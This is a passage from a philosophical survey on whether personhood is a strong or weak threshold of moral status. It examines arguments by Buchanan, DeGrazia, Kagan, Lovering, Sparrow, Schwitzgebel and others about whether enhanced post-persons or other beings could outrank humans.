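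Wilson answered that DeGrazia had given no reason to disbelieve the moral equality assumption. He also thought that, even if DeGrazia were right about status, it was unclear whether his practical conclusions about weighing human against animal interests would follow. On the first point, a defender of thresholds can say that the comparison between the two gaps is irrelevant because humans have crossed the line and dogs haven't, however far above it anyone else is. But this reply works only if the line separates beings who have the capacity from beings who lack it, and DeGrazia denied that it does.

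Buchanan replied that even the most intelligent dogs are not accountable for reasons in a weak form. A dog may learn that biting guests leads to a scolding without having any idea why it shouldn't bite them. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, DeGrazia conceded that Buchanan "makes a decent case" about dogs.

Small children are a harder case for Buchanan. A four-year-old who stops hitting her brother because it hurts him is responding to a reason, even if she does so unreliably. Most children go from there to adult accountability by small steps, none of which seems to add a new capacity. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that Buchanan's view can be read as saying either that any accountability is enough for personhood or that a certain amount is needed.

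If any ability to respond to reasons is enough, the four-year-old is already a person, and Buchanan doesn't have to justify a cut-off partway up the scale. A being that is close to having this ability still lacks it, just as water that is close to freezing is still liquid. The paper objects that physics can explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, but we have no comparable account of when a set of mental abilities first amounts to autonomy. This makes it very hard to decide which animals and infants qualify. It matters less for post-persons, since a being far above the human range could clearly give and heed reasons.

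If personhood requires a certain amount of the capacity, children and perhaps dogs can have some of it without being persons. But then the amount matters up to the threshold, and Buchanan has to explain why having more makes no difference beyond it. The variations objection and DeGrazia's comparison also apply again.

Buchanan therefore does better to say that any amount is enough, but this still doesn't give him a strong threshold. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that any being with any autonomy has some rights that limit what others may do to it for the greater good. But he adds that "the higher the level of autonomy, the stronger the rights". On Kagan's view, these rights have a natural starting point, but there is no level of autonomy at which they stop getting stronger. To reject this view, Buchanan needs the fourth step of his argument as well as the second.

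Terrill (2021) argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* that the Respect Model itself requires us to rank post-persons above humans. Suppose full moral status is the highest possible status and belongs to beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities. Terrill reasons that once post-persons existed, human capacities would count as rudimentary by comparison, so humans would have only partial status.

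Terrill's argument treats "sophisticated" as a relative term, like "tall", but accountability, as Buchanan understands it, is not relative. If you can follow an argument and reply to it, you can still do so after someone much better at arguing arrives. Terrill also defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours, so accepting that they exist means accepting that there is such a status, which Buchanan disputes.

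### How much the argument rules out

Buchanan's third step concerns how we may treat a being, which does not always reflect its moral status. DeGrazia observes that he may stop his young daughter from drinking alcohol for her own good, but doing the same to a competent adult would raise a serious moral problem. The adult's developed capacity to make decisions explains the difference, but DeGrazia doesn't think it gives the adult a higher status than the child. Similarly, we may have to reason with persons simply because they can respond to reasons, which sheep can't. It would take a further argument to show that this capacity also makes a person's life count for more than a sheep's.

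This affects the fourth step too. If a higher status consists in greater weight, post-persons could have a higher status than us without being entitled to any new form of treatment. Buchanan may be right that letting the brilliant patient die would be no worse than letting anyone else die, but the example doesn't show this. It shows only that the doctor would owe that patient the same explanation as anyone else.

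Even if all five steps are correct, they concern only accountability. Neiders points out that post-persons would still be possible if some capacity unrelated to personhood could give a being a higher status than persons have. His comparison with a driving licence can illustrate this. Driving a car well, even extremely well, doesn't entitle you to drive a heavy lorry, but passing a different test might.

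Status already has more than one source in the Respect Model. Animals have some status because they can feel, but a sheep would not become a person by feeling pain more sharply, because personhood requires a different capacity. Buchanan's first step identifies which beings have the status of persons, but it doesn't show that accountability is the last capacity that could raise a being's status.

Buchanan holds that the idea of a higher status is unconvincing until someone can say what the higher threshold would be like. He does not claim to have proved that post-persons are impossible, and, as Agar notes, he warned against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

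## Why might personhood be only a weak threshold?

Several philosophers argue that a ceiling on moral status is implausible, whatever capacity status depends on. If they are right and human persons are equals, then personhood must be a weak threshold. But most of their arguments also count against the claim that human persons have equal status despite their different capacities. Someone who fully accepts these arguments ends up with the scalar view, on which people who reason better have a higher status.

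### Losing a little and gaining a lot

Suppose there is a strong threshold at 10 on the scale used earlier, where human persons range from 10 to 30. Someone at exactly 10 who loses one point is no longer a person, and others may be permitted to treat them in ways that were unthinkable before. If they gain one point instead, or 190, their status stays the same. According to Gray, the philosopher Stan Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously without a compelling reason for it. Gray uses Husi's argument to support Agar's weak thresholds.

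Husi makes a similar point in *Are we truly equal?*, a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee article about his work. Someone who thinks people are equals because they all have more than some amount x of rationality must also claim that having more than a larger amount, y, makes no difference, and showing that x matters does not establish this. Husi adds that even if everyone were equally rational, a related quality that people have in different amounts, such as intelligence, might also matter.

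Asymmetries of this kind can sometimes be explained. A rope that is a metre too short to reach a stranded climber is useless, but a metre to spare adds nothing, because the rope's purpose is only to reach the climber. Buchanan's argument from accountability would explain the asymmetry in moral status similarly, since a being who can give and heed reasons already has all that the status of persons requires. Husi's argument therefore shows that a strong threshold needs an explanation, but doesn't rule one out.

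A weak threshold removes only part of the asymmetry. If there is a second bar at 60, a being at 10 can rise in status by gaining more than 50 points, so some gains now matter. But any smaller gain still makes no difference, while losing a single point does. The asymmetry is reversed for a being at 59, which could lose 49 points without losing status but would rise if it gained two. If we should reject strong thresholds because they treat gains and losses so differently, we should be suspicious of weak thresholds too. Of the three views, only the scalar view avoids this asymmetry.

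Husi concludes that humans are not moral equals, but he does not conclude that there are weak thresholds. In one of his examples, a lifeboat has room for either Gandhi or Hitler. He argues that if the two were equals, it should be impossible to choose between them. The example doesn't show that their moral status differs, since we might prefer to save Gandhi because of what each man has done. Husi also denies that his view supports racism. He thinks white supremacists are wrong because race has nothing to do with whatever determines moral status.

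### Does more always count for more?

Kirby's *The Problem of Basic Equality* (2024) discusses a more general version of Husi's worry, which Richard Arneson calls the "pressure of reason". If having some rationality gives a being some moral worth, we would expect more rationality to give it more worth. Kirby treats this as a presumption that good arguments could defeat, but it puts the burden of proof on those who believe in equality.

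One response is to base equality on a property that does not come in degrees. Kirby distinguishes two kinds that philosophers have used. Rawls's range property requires a minimum level of some trait, while what Kirby calls a bare property requires only some amount of it. Anything with any length at all, for instance, has the bare property of having a length. Kirby argues that both kinds only move the pressure of reason elsewhere. Even if all persons are equally "rational to some degree", we can ask why that should matter so much if the degree doesn't matter at all.

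A more direct response is to deny the presumption. Miklosi (2022), in *The problem of equal moral status*, argues that the puzzle arises only if we assume that every difference in a valuable property is a reason for a corresponding difference in how we respond to those who have it. Miklosi thinks this assumption is false in general, and false of the value of rational beings. Friendship may be a counterexample. You might be loyal to a friend partly because she is kind, but meeting someone slightly kinder gives you no reason to transfer some of your loyalty.

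If Miklosi is right, a range of capacity over which status stays level is not inherently suspicious. This helps defenders of both weak and strong thresholds. It does not show how wide the range is, because some very large variations in capacity might call for a different response even if most don't.

### Lovering's quasigod

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren defended a version of the strong threshold. On her view, a being's moral status rises in proportion to its morally relevant properties, such as sentience, reason and moral agency, until it reaches full moral status. Further increases in those properties cannot raise its status any higher. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, calls this the Principle of Full Moral Status and criticises two of her arguments for it.

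Warren first argues on practical grounds that few people could hope to live well without the rights that come with full moral status. Lovering objects that this conflicts with Warren's own definition, on which a being has moral status because its needs matter in their own right, and not merely because protecting it benefits others. He also worries that if practical goals can determine status, a racist whose goal is for white people to flourish could use the same argument to give full status only to them. Warren might reply that moral agency takes precedence over practical goals, and that adults of every race are moral agents. But she grants infants full status partly for practical reasons, so the racist could still deny it to infants who aren't white.

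The practical argument would not establish a ceiling even if Lovering's objections failed. It shows at most that all humans should have strong protections, which they could have even if personhood were only a weak threshold.

Warren's second argument is that her principle explains what many people already believe. They think we owe more to a chimpanzee than to a mouse, more to a human than to a chimpanzee, and the same to any two ordinary adult humans. The principle implies all three beliefs, but a view with a weak threshold could imply them too. The two views would differ only about a being far above the human range.

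Lovering imagines that you have to destroy or hurt one of two beings. The first is an extraterrestrial with the capacities of an ordinary human adult. The second, which Lovering calls "quasigod", is a natural being whose capacities are millions of times greater. On Warren's principle they have the same status, so the only fair way to choose would be something like tossing a coin. Lovering finds this strongly counterintuitive and suspects many others would too.

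Warren might object that we can't learn anything from an example as fanciful as quasigod, but Lovering points out that she tests her own principles on androids and self-aware robots. He also sees no contradiction in the idea that consciousness could increase without limit. For any conscious being, we can imagine another that attends to more things at once, feels them more intensely or understands them more deeply.

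The example is flawed because quasigod, like the person in the burning building, may simply have more at stake. Death might deprive it of a far richer life, and if it feels things more intensely, the same injury might cause it more pain. If the stakes were equal, tossing a coin would be much less obviously a mistake.

Lovering then compares two ordinary adults who differ only in how well they can reason. He thinks it would be worse for the better reasoner to die or suffer, and that tossing a coin would again be the wrong way to choose between them. This verdict supports the scalar view, but far fewer people are likely to share it.

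A defender of a weak threshold can agree with Lovering about quasigod and disagree with him about the two adults. If most people would give both of those answers, a weak threshold describes their intuitions better than either of its rivals. But it doesn't explain why a difference of millions should matter if the difference between two adults doesn't. Lovering claims to have shown that these two arguments for Warren's principle are badly flawed, but not to have refuted the principle.

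### Kagan's slope and Kagan's steps

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues for the scalar view from two premises. The mental features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and those who have more of them count for more unless something prevents this. It follows that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish, and that there could be "superior beings" whose status is higher than ours. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but not unacceptable.

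Kagan is more concerned about what he calls the problem of normal variation. Ordinary adults differ in their mental capacities, so their moral status should differ slightly too. One reply is that these differences are trivial compared with the gap between a fly and a person, so we can ignore them in practice. This mostly satisfies Kagan, but he knows many people will want a reason to think humans are exactly equal.

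Kagan therefore considers a view on which status rises through the animal kingdom, levels off across the human range, and perhaps starts to rise again above it. This view has a weak threshold, although he doesn't use the term. He objects that it is hard to see what could be so special about the human range that small differences in capacity make no difference to status "here and here alone".

Kagan thinks it more plausible that status is level over many ranges, so that the graph looks like a staircase. His argument rests on what he calls practical realism, the view that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limitations. We can't investigate the mind of every animal we meet, and the more categories we use, the more often we will misclassify animals. The best rules would therefore have only a few levels of status, probably no more than about six,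 and would usually assign animals to them by species or broader biological group.

To illustrate, Kagan suggests one level for persons and five for other animals:

- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

He allows for exceptions in clear cases. If a "supervitamin" turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, we should give it the same status as ourselves.

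With so few levels, all ordinary adult humans would almost certainly share one. Kagan adds that if we ever met superior beings, we might need a few more levels. In this system, personhood is a weak threshold because the practical considerations that make status flat across the human range also produce flat stretches all the way up the scale. The human range is therefore no longer a strange exception.

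But these considerations depend on who is applying the rules, and Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, argues that this leads to contradictory verdicts. Kagan intends his levels as literal moral truths, not useful approximations. Suppose a human named Luka thinks that he and another human, Peter, both have a status of 1. An alien who can reliably distinguish 100,000 levels of status can tell that Peter has slightly greater capacities, and gives Peter 1.1 and Luka 1.

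Now suppose a doctor can save only one of them. Before we take status into account, the rest of Luka's life is worth 1.05 and the rest of Peter's is worth 1. On the human system, the doctor should save Luka, by 1.05 to 1. On the alien's system, we multiply Peter's 1 by 1.1, so the doctor should save Peter, by 1.1 to 1.05. Ouyang finds it implausible that both answers could be right.

Kagan could say that each system applies only to the agents it suits, so that a human doctor should save Luka and an alien doctor should save Peter. This avoids the contradiction, but then Peter doesn't have a single moral status, because how much he counts depends partly on the abilities of whoever is dealing with him. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that status is how much a being counts in its own right.

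Ouyang also points out that future humans may become much better at detecting differences between minds. They could then use a finer system, and ordinary adults would again be unequal. Enhancement makes this problem more pressing, since a being at 200 would presumably be better than we are at telling the human at 12 from the human at 28. If Kagan's theory is correct, creating such beings could make ordinary humans unequal, at least under the rules that applied to the new beings, even though the humans had not changed.

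### Is every bar arbitrary?

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, by Timmer and Giacomo Floris, develops another objection, which concerns where a threshold is placed rather than what happens above it. Wherever we put the threshold, one being will just reach it and another will fall just short. The tiny difference in capacity between them doesn't seem to justify any real difference in status. If a being needs 5 units of autonomy to be a person, for example, it is unclear why the requirement should be 5 rather than 4 or 6.

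Buchanan, Carter and Thomas Christiano all give the usual reply that the threshold is merely vague. Timmer and Floris think this confuses vagueness with arbitrariness. A threshold is vague if there is no fact about which side of it some levels of capacity fall on, however much we know about the being in question. It is arbitrary if we lack a good reason for putting it at one level rather than another. With the voting age, for example, three is clearly too low and 30 is clearly too high. We might be able to narrow the range to between 16 and 21, but we would still have no good reason to choose one particular age within it.

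They give two reasons why vagueness doesn't solve the problem. First, a vague region has edges too. One being will be just inside it and another just outside, and we can ask why so small a difference should matter. Second, vagueness is less acceptable when more is at stake. Parents can tell a child to play outside until it gets dark, even though there is no exact moment when that happens. It is much harder to accept that a line this vague could determine whether others may kill someone for the greater good.

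The first reason is open to dispute. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man goes from clearly not bald to borderline bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is borderline bald, because the edges of a vague region may themselves be vague. The second reason does not depend on sharp edges, so it is harder to answer.

McMahan has proposed giving an intermediate status to beings near the threshold. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that this does not solve the problem, and that equality must rest on a property that has no threshold. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences. If nothing else affected status, this would rule out post-persons, because no being could have this capacity more truly than we do, but it would also make every conscious animal our equal.

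Basing equality on having any autonomy at all has a similar problem. Timmer and Floris borrow an example from Arneson of a creature that makes only three choices in its life, one per decade, and each time chooses to have lunch. It has some autonomy, so it would be our equal. They conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds, even though any threshold will be arbitrary.

### Making less depend on the bar

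Timmer and Floris therefore propose that thresholds should matter less. Their "moderate discontinuity view" has two parts:

- **The Moderate Claim:** beings who are close to a threshold but on opposite sides of it differ only moderately in status.
- **The Degree Claim:** if beings on opposite sides of a threshold differ greatly in status, this is because of how far they are from it.

They illustrate the view with their own scale, on which the threshold is at 5, a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6, and an adult is at 10. On what they call the strong discontinuity view, the dolphin has a status of 4 and the child a status of 10. On a moderate view, the child's status might be only 6.

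If the adult and the child are equals, and the child's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's, then so is the adult's. If status kept rising above the threshold, the adult could rank far above the dolphin, but would then outrank the child too. Timmer and Floris conclude that we can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons have a much higher status than animals, and they give up the second belief.

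They would still give priority to a human when a human and a dolphin had the same thing at stake. But entertainment or a modest medical benefit for humans would not justify harming dolphins or apes. The argument applies most directly to animals near the threshold. A mouse, which is much further below it, could still have a much lower status than any person.

Someone who wants to keep both beliefs could replace the jump with a steep slope. Suppose status rises smoothly from 4 to 10 as capacity rises from 4 to 6, and stays at 10 above that. The child and the adult would be equals, both would be far above the dolphin, and no tiny difference in capacity would make a large difference in status. Timmer and Floris could reply that this only changes what needs explaining, which is now why capacity should matter so much between 4 and 6 and not at all between 6 and 10.

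### A big jump is not a strong threshold

The "strong" in "strong discontinuity" describes the size of the jump at the bar, not what happens above it, so a strong discontinuity can occur at either a strong or a weak threshold. The table uses Timmer and Floris's scale, with a second bar at 40 for the weak thresholds. The statuses of 4 and 10 in the first row come from their example, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

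| | Dolphin at 4 | Child at 6 | Adult at 10 | Enhanced being at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump, strong threshold | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Large jump, weak threshold | 4 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Small jump, strong threshold | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Small jump, weak threshold | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The arbitrariness objection counts against the first two rows, but it gives us no reason to prefer a weak threshold to a strong one. If anything, it is a bigger problem for weak thresholds, because a view with two thresholds is arbitrary in two places.

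But if the moderate discontinuity view is right, it also limits how far post-persons could rank above us. On the earlier scale, with bars at 10 and 60, a being at 59 is a mere person and has the same status as we do. A being at 61 is a post-person, but its status can be only moderately higher than that of the being at 59, and therefore than ours. If all post-persons are equals, the being at 200 also has a status only moderately higher than ours.

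Post-persons could then matter somewhat more than humans, but not vastly more. DeGrazia compares the gap between post-persons and persons to the gap between persons and animals, and on this view neither gap need be very large. The being at 200 could have a far higher status than ours only if there were several more thresholds between us, or if status kept rising above 60. In the second case, post-persons would not all have equal status.

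### Why would the level stretch end?

A defender of a weak threshold still has to explain why differences in capacity start to matter again at the second bar. They can't explain this by saying that differences within the level stretch are too small to matter, because the beings at 10 and 59 differ by 49 points and have the same status, while the beings at 59 and 61 differ by two points and don't. The defender could say that a being's distance from the first bar is what counts, but this restates the view without explaining why 50 points should be the limit.

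The defender might instead appeal to the range of human ability, as Agar does. But if the level stretch ended exactly where human ability now ends, a child born tomorrow who reasoned slightly better than anyone before her would be a post-person, which hardly anyone would accept. So the stretch presumably extends some way beyond the most able human, and the human range doesn't determine how far. Kagan's practical realism could set an endpoint, but it would change with the abilities of those applying the rules.

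A more promising explanation is that something new appears at the second threshold, as accountability is supposed to appear at the first. Gray notes that McMahan raised the possibility of an emergent property that would give a being access to a higher status. This would explain why status stays level for so long between the thresholds, since it would not rise until a being had enough capacity for the new property to emerge. It would also give us a reason to put the second threshold in one place rather than another. But we can't judge whether such a property would raise a being's status without knowing what it is.

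## Can anyone describe a threshold above personhood?

Buchanan will not believe in a higher moral status until someone says what the threshold for it would be like. Agar agrees that people who believe in such a status need to answer him, but thinks they could either describe the criteria for it or explain why nobody can describe them even though they exist. Agar takes the second approach, and several other philosophers have tried the first.

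Buchanan's own account of personhood is a fair guide to what he wants from a description of a higher threshold. It names a property, accountability for reasons, that we can usually recognise, and it explains why having that property changes how others may treat you. Astonishing abilities are easy to describe. Agar, for example, imagines beings who do enormously difficult sums in their heads and absorb all 20 volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes. We could easily test whether someone can read the dictionary that fast, but nobody can say why this ability should give anyone a stronger right not to be killed.

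Neiders thinks a higher status could come from more of the capacity that makes someone a person, but only if this capacity is not a "threshold ability", meaning one that never turns a person into a different kind of being, however much it improves. His example comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons are beings with desires about their own desires, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. Someone could have many more of these desires than the rest of us and act on them more successfully, but she would still be doing the same sort of thing as the smoker. Neiders doesn't decide whether practical rationality is also a threshold ability, but he thinks Agar can't settle the matter just by introducing a new kind of threshold.

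### The post-persons of 2145

DeGrazia has made the most detailed attempt to describe post-persons. He imagines that by 2145, planned genetic modification has produced a sizeable population of enhanced humans. They typically speak 10 to 12 languages, because they never lose a small child's ease in learning them. They remember their early years clearly, and can tell with little effort how their biology and surroundings incline them to think and act. They find it embarrassing to have evolved from creatures so prone to superstition and faulty logic.

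Their moral abilities matter most to DeGrazia's argument. These beings are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and are very good at foreseeing the consequences of their choices. They suffer from weakness of will so rarely that they regard it as a psychological disorder. A human who resolves to visit her mother every week may have stopped by March, but one of these beings would know from the start whether she could keep such a resolution, and would keep it once she had made it.

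The beings of 2145 disagree about whether they outrank us. Some think that they alone are nearly inviolable, and that ordinary humans flattered themselves by claiming the same protection. Members of this camp disagree about whether we rank above other animals or share a level with them. In the opposing camp, some think that being a person is enough for the highest status, and others think that sentience is enough. Those who favor sentience cite Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer as ancient sources of wisdom.

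DeGrazia isn't sure which of them is right. He claims only that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. This would be true whether both rankings were justified or neither was, and DeGrazia is tentatively inclined to drop levels of status altogether. So the comparison doesn't show that post-persons are possible, but it is a challenge to people who rank humans above animals and want nothing ranked above humans. They need a reason for ranking us above dogs that isn't also a reason for ranking the beings of 2145 above us. Buchanan proposes accountability as that reason.

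### More admirable, or higher in status?

Much of DeGrazia's description fits Buchanan's view that such beings would be more admirable than us but not higher in moral status. Humans already differ in impartiality and strength of will, and we praise people who have a lot of either, but we don't think killing someone is less wrong because she breaks her resolutions. The beings of 2145 would make excellent judges, which is a reason to let them run the courts but not to rescue them first from a fire.

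DeGrazia could reply that he is describing what these beings are able to do, not only how well they behave. On a Kantian view, a great improvement in the ability to make moral judgments is at least the right sort of thing to affect status, whereas a better memory for vocabulary is not. But this reply raises Buchanan's dilemma: either level-headed humans have a higher moral status than those who panic, or DeGrazia has to say where the new threshold lies.

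The story of 2145 does contain a candidate threshold. Some of its post-persons divide beings with moral status into reliable moral agents and sentient beings of lesser capacities. DeGrazia can't say exactly how reliable an agent would have to be, but if the exact position of every threshold is arbitrary, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues, Buchanan can't fairly ask him to. Clear cases on each side should be enough, and DeGrazia has ordinary humans below the threshold and the post-persons of 2145 above it.

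The bigger problem is that DeGrazia has a possible criterion but no account of why meeting it should raise a being's status. When a being becomes accountable, others can reason with it for the first time. It is hard to find a comparable change when a moral agent goes from being right most of the time to being right nearly always. We would trust it more and check its work less. An airline might likewise let a pilot with a flawless record fly in worse weather, but it wouldn't give her priority over the passengers in an evacuation.

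In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, DeGrazia finds Buchanan's claim that only accountability matters "somewhat arbitrary", and perhaps ad hoc. Other philosophers have based the status of persons on awareness of oneself over time, agency, symbolic thought, or moral agency in a broader sense than accountability. DeGrazia thinks these proposals are no less plausible than Buchanan's, and points to evidence that the characteristics come in various forms and degrees.

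If he is right, Buchanan can't dismiss the beings of 2145 just by saying that both they and we are accountable. They also know themselves far better than we know ourselves, and that might matter. But the longer list doesn't make a second threshold easier to find. Each item is a property proposed as the basis of the status persons already have, and if that property comes in degrees, we can ask again how much more of it would raise a person's status.

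Agar thinks post-persons are possible but that DeGrazia's description of them fails. He calls it a "constructive" account because it tries to describe enhanced beings in a way that shows why others would owe them more. He expects all such accounts to fail because he thinks mere persons can't understand the criteria for a higher status.

### Does respect require a higher threshold?

DeGrazia held that anyone who accepts the Respect Model should acknowledge a second threshold. Terrill goes further and argues that the model's principles require us to rank post-persons above ourselves. He claims that human capacities would count as rudimentary next to theirs. He also suggests that failing to recognise their higher worth would be disrespectful, like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic.

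Explaining long division to the best mathematician alive would be insulting because it misjudges what she can do. Her colleagues can recognise her superior ability and still think that her life counts for exactly as much as theirs. We could likewise recognise the abilities of post-persons without ranking their moral status above ours.

Terrill grants, for the sake of argument, Buchanan's claim that moral status has a ceiling. He pictures moral status as a line from zero to one. Post-persons take the top position, and humans, who had thought it was theirs, move down to partial status. He therefore raises the requirement for reaching the existing top level instead of adding a new level above it.

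Terrill then needs to say what the new requirement is, but he deliberately avoids giving a full account of it. He suggests that post-persons' abilities might be as remote from ours as the language of the Heptapods, the aliens in Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", which reflects a completely different experience of time. Experiencing time differently is an impressive trait, but Terrill doesn't explain why it should make a being's pain or death matter more, so the example doesn't give us a criterion for higher moral status.

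Terrill does answer a question facing anyone who proposes a second threshold: whether humans might already share the status of those above it. Some people say that young children have the same status as adults because they will develop adult capacities. By the same reasoning, if engineers could turn any of us into a post-person, perhaps we should already have the higher status. Terrill thinks the cases differ because children normally develop adult capacities, whereas humans don't normally become post-persons. We are more like an animal whose status scientists could raise by adding human stem cells, and that possibility doesn't lead us to treat ordinary animals as if they already had the higher status.

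### New capacities and new interests

Sparrow thinks post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests. He starts from the way some utilitarians distinguish persons from many other animals. Ordinary adult humans can want to go on existing and many animals can't, so death frustrates an interest of ours that those animals don't have. A being with capacities we lack might similarly have interests we lack. Sparrow suggests that post-persons might be telepathic, live for hundreds of centuries, or experience pleasures we can't imagine, and that any of these would very likely establish a new threshold.

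Besides listing impressive traits, Sparrow explains how a trait could matter morally. A new capacity creates a new interest, which others then have to take into account. Suppose that telepaths suffer terribly when they can't sense each other's thoughts. We would have a strong reason not to shut a telepath in a shielded room, and that reason wouldn't apply to a human. But it wouldn't follow that a telepath's burnt hand matters more than a human's. As Timmer argues, having more rights doesn't necessarily mean having a higher status.

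Long lives and unimaginable pleasures would give a being more to lose, but, as with Lovering's quasigod, that isn't the same as a higher status. A woman of 20 usually has more years to lose than a woman of 70, but few people conclude that she has a higher moral status.

Sparrow could reply that this objection also undermines the threshold at personhood. If telepathy only gives its owner more at stake, perhaps the desire to go on existing only gives humans more at stake than sheep. This is a good reply to anyone who bases the status of persons on their interests, but Buchanan doesn't. According to Sparrow, Buchanan accepts that beings with more or stronger interests might outrank us on an interest-based account, but thinks such accounts are implausible because they can't mark a threshold between persons and non-persons.

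### Could the bar for accountability move?

Sparrow's other suggestion uses Buchanan's own criterion. Sparrow argues that our way of life and our assumptions about basic human needs determine what we recognise as giving a reason. We take ordinary human abilities as the baseline, but post-persons would have a different one and might not count what we do as reasoning.

Buchanan had already suggested that post-persons might develop a form of social cooperation too demanding for mere persons to join, and might gain extra civil and political rights as a result. Sparrow adds that post-persons might hold each other to account within this system and come to use participation in it as their test of whether a being can reason. They might then see us as we see children, who can give and understand some reasons but not enough to pass our own test. Sparrow imagines beings who live for 100,000 years and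 regard humans as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Beings who communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to recognise coherent claims in our speech.

Unlike the proposals about telepathy and long life, Sparrow's suggestion uses a criterion that Buchanan already accepts, accountability, and changes only the amount required. But it does not add a second threshold above personhood. If the post-persons were right, we would no longer count as persons, so we would be below the only threshold. Someone could therefore accept Sparrow's suggestion and still call personhood a strong threshold.

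Post-persons could be wrong to believe that we can't reason. A tourist who speaks no Hungarian can't take part in a debate in the Hungarian parliament, but she can ask an English-speaking police officer why he is arresting her and understand his answer. Similarly, we might have nothing to contribute to post-persons' debates but still be able to object when one of them hurt us. Their more powerful minds should also make it easier for them to understand us than for us to understand them. Sparrow's suggestion would work only if the gap between our minds and theirs were so wide that they couldn't exchange reasons with us even slowly and in simplified form.

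The comparison with children helps Sparrow less than it seems to. Parents don't treat a four-year-old as fully accountable, but few of them think the child's life counts for less than their own. If a child can have the same status as an adult without meeting adult standards of accountability, humans might also have the same status as post-persons without meeting theirs. Someone who ties status strictly to accountability can't accept this, but then has to accept that the four-year-old may have a lower status than an adult.

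### More of the same, something new, or more than one

Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have a higher status than humans, without assuming a Kantian account of what status depends on.

On the first, a being has vastly more of something we already think matters, though theories differ about what that is. A utilitarian might think of a "superpleasure machine" capable of far more happiness than any human, and someone who bases status on rationality might think of a far better reasoner. Others think activities such as friendship, creative play and imaginative thought give human life its special value, and might think of a being who flourished in these much more than we can. The difficulty is that we don't rank humans' moral status by how much of these things they have.

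Schwitzgebel sees two ways around it. The being might have so much more that the difference became one of kind. Or it might formally be our equal but deserve greater weight in practice, as when utilitarians save a human before a mouse because the human's experiences are richer. The second isn't a higher status in the sense that Buchanan disputes, since the being would just have more at stake. The first faces the same problem as DeGrazia's account, because Schwitzgebel doesn't say how much more would make a difference in kind, or why.

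His second route involves a capacity that we lack and can't conceive of. A sea turtle can perhaps feel pleasure and pain, but it can't consider ethical norms and decide to follow them. Humans can do both, which may be why we have a higher status. Some other being might do both and also have a further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z. We could no more imagine Z than a sea turtle could understand cryptocurrency.

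You can reject this possibility if you think status depends on just one thing, such as pleasure. It is harder to reject if you think several things contribute to status, because there is no clear reason to think humans have all of them. The Respect Model is a view of this second kind, so anyone who holds it should take the possibility seriously. But Z is only a name for whatever would meet Buchanan's demand. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he can present the idea only in the abstract, and claims just that he isn't sure it is impossible.

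The third route starts from the principle that each person counts for one. This is easy to apply to humans, who have separate bodies, but Schwitzgebel thinks it might be hard to apply to AI persons, if there ever are any, because they might merge, divide, overlap or make backup copies. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge them. It isn't clear whether it should count as one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no right answer. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. If every copy had a vote, for example, the monster could win a village election by splitting the night before. But if all hundred copies were trapped in a fire, it would seem wrong for rescuers to count them as one.

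This route doesn't require a superior mind, since each copy could be no cleverer, happier or more virtuous than the average human. That also makes it doubtful that the monster would have a higher status. A hundred people in a burning building have a stronger claim on the fire brigade than one person does, but none of them has a higher status than he does. If the monster deserves extra weight only because it is many persons, all the persons involved could still have equal status, as Buchanan assumes.

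Schwitzgebel describes another case that is harder to explain in this way, a huge entity, or cluster of overlapping entities, with as much mental capacity and activity as several humans. It isn't fully unified, but nobody can divide it into separate humanlike parts either. We might estimate how many humans it is equivalent to and give it the same consideration as that many people. Or we might treat it as one complex being whose interests deserve much more weight than a single human's, which would make it a post-person. The criterion would then be something like having several persons' worth of mind without being several persons. This is more definite than Z, but if a being counts for more because more is going on in its mind, we again need to know why a human with an unusually rich mental life doesn't also count for more than other people.

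### A second threshold in pregnancy

The idea that one being might count as more than one also appears in a proposal about people who already exist. In *A new argument on personhood, based on pregnancy*, Robinson (2023) argues that if we accept a threshold for personhood, there are reasons to recognise a second one that women reach by becoming pregnant. They would have a superior moral status while pregnant. Other philosophers have discussed a second threshold for cognitively enhanced beings, but Robinson regards those scenarios as science fiction and associates them with an enthusiasm for superheroes. In her view, memorising hundreds of thousands of digits of pi would probably not be much use, whereas creating a new human being is useful and some people can already do it.

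Her argument concerns the woman's status, not the fetus's. She holds that, on almost any view of the fetus, a pregnant woman is herself "more than one". She adds that the human species can't survive without pregnant women, and that there are reasons of justice to recognise a higher status for them. She thinks they should be treated somewhat better, but not in every respect. She says her proposal implies nothing about whether abortion is permissible.

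Robinson's criterion is much clearer than the others, because doctors can test for pregnancy and there are few borderline cases. Pregnancy also has nothing to do with how well someone reasons, so one could agree with Buchanan that no improvement in practical rationality would raise a person's status and still accept a second threshold of this kind. Robinson says that her approach promotes human equality. But if her criterion is right, Buchanan's moral equality assumption is already false of people alive today.

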